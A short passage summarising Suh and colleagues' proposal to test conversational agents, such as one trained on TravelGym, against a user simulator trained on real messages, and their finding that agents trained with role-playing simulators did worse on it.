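Suh and colleagues suggest testing an agent with a kind of simulator it didn't train with as an easy first check. In their experiments, assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator trained on real messages, which matched their disappointing results with people. An agent trained on TravelGym would be tested with a simulated traveller trained on real conversations and able to answer general questions.
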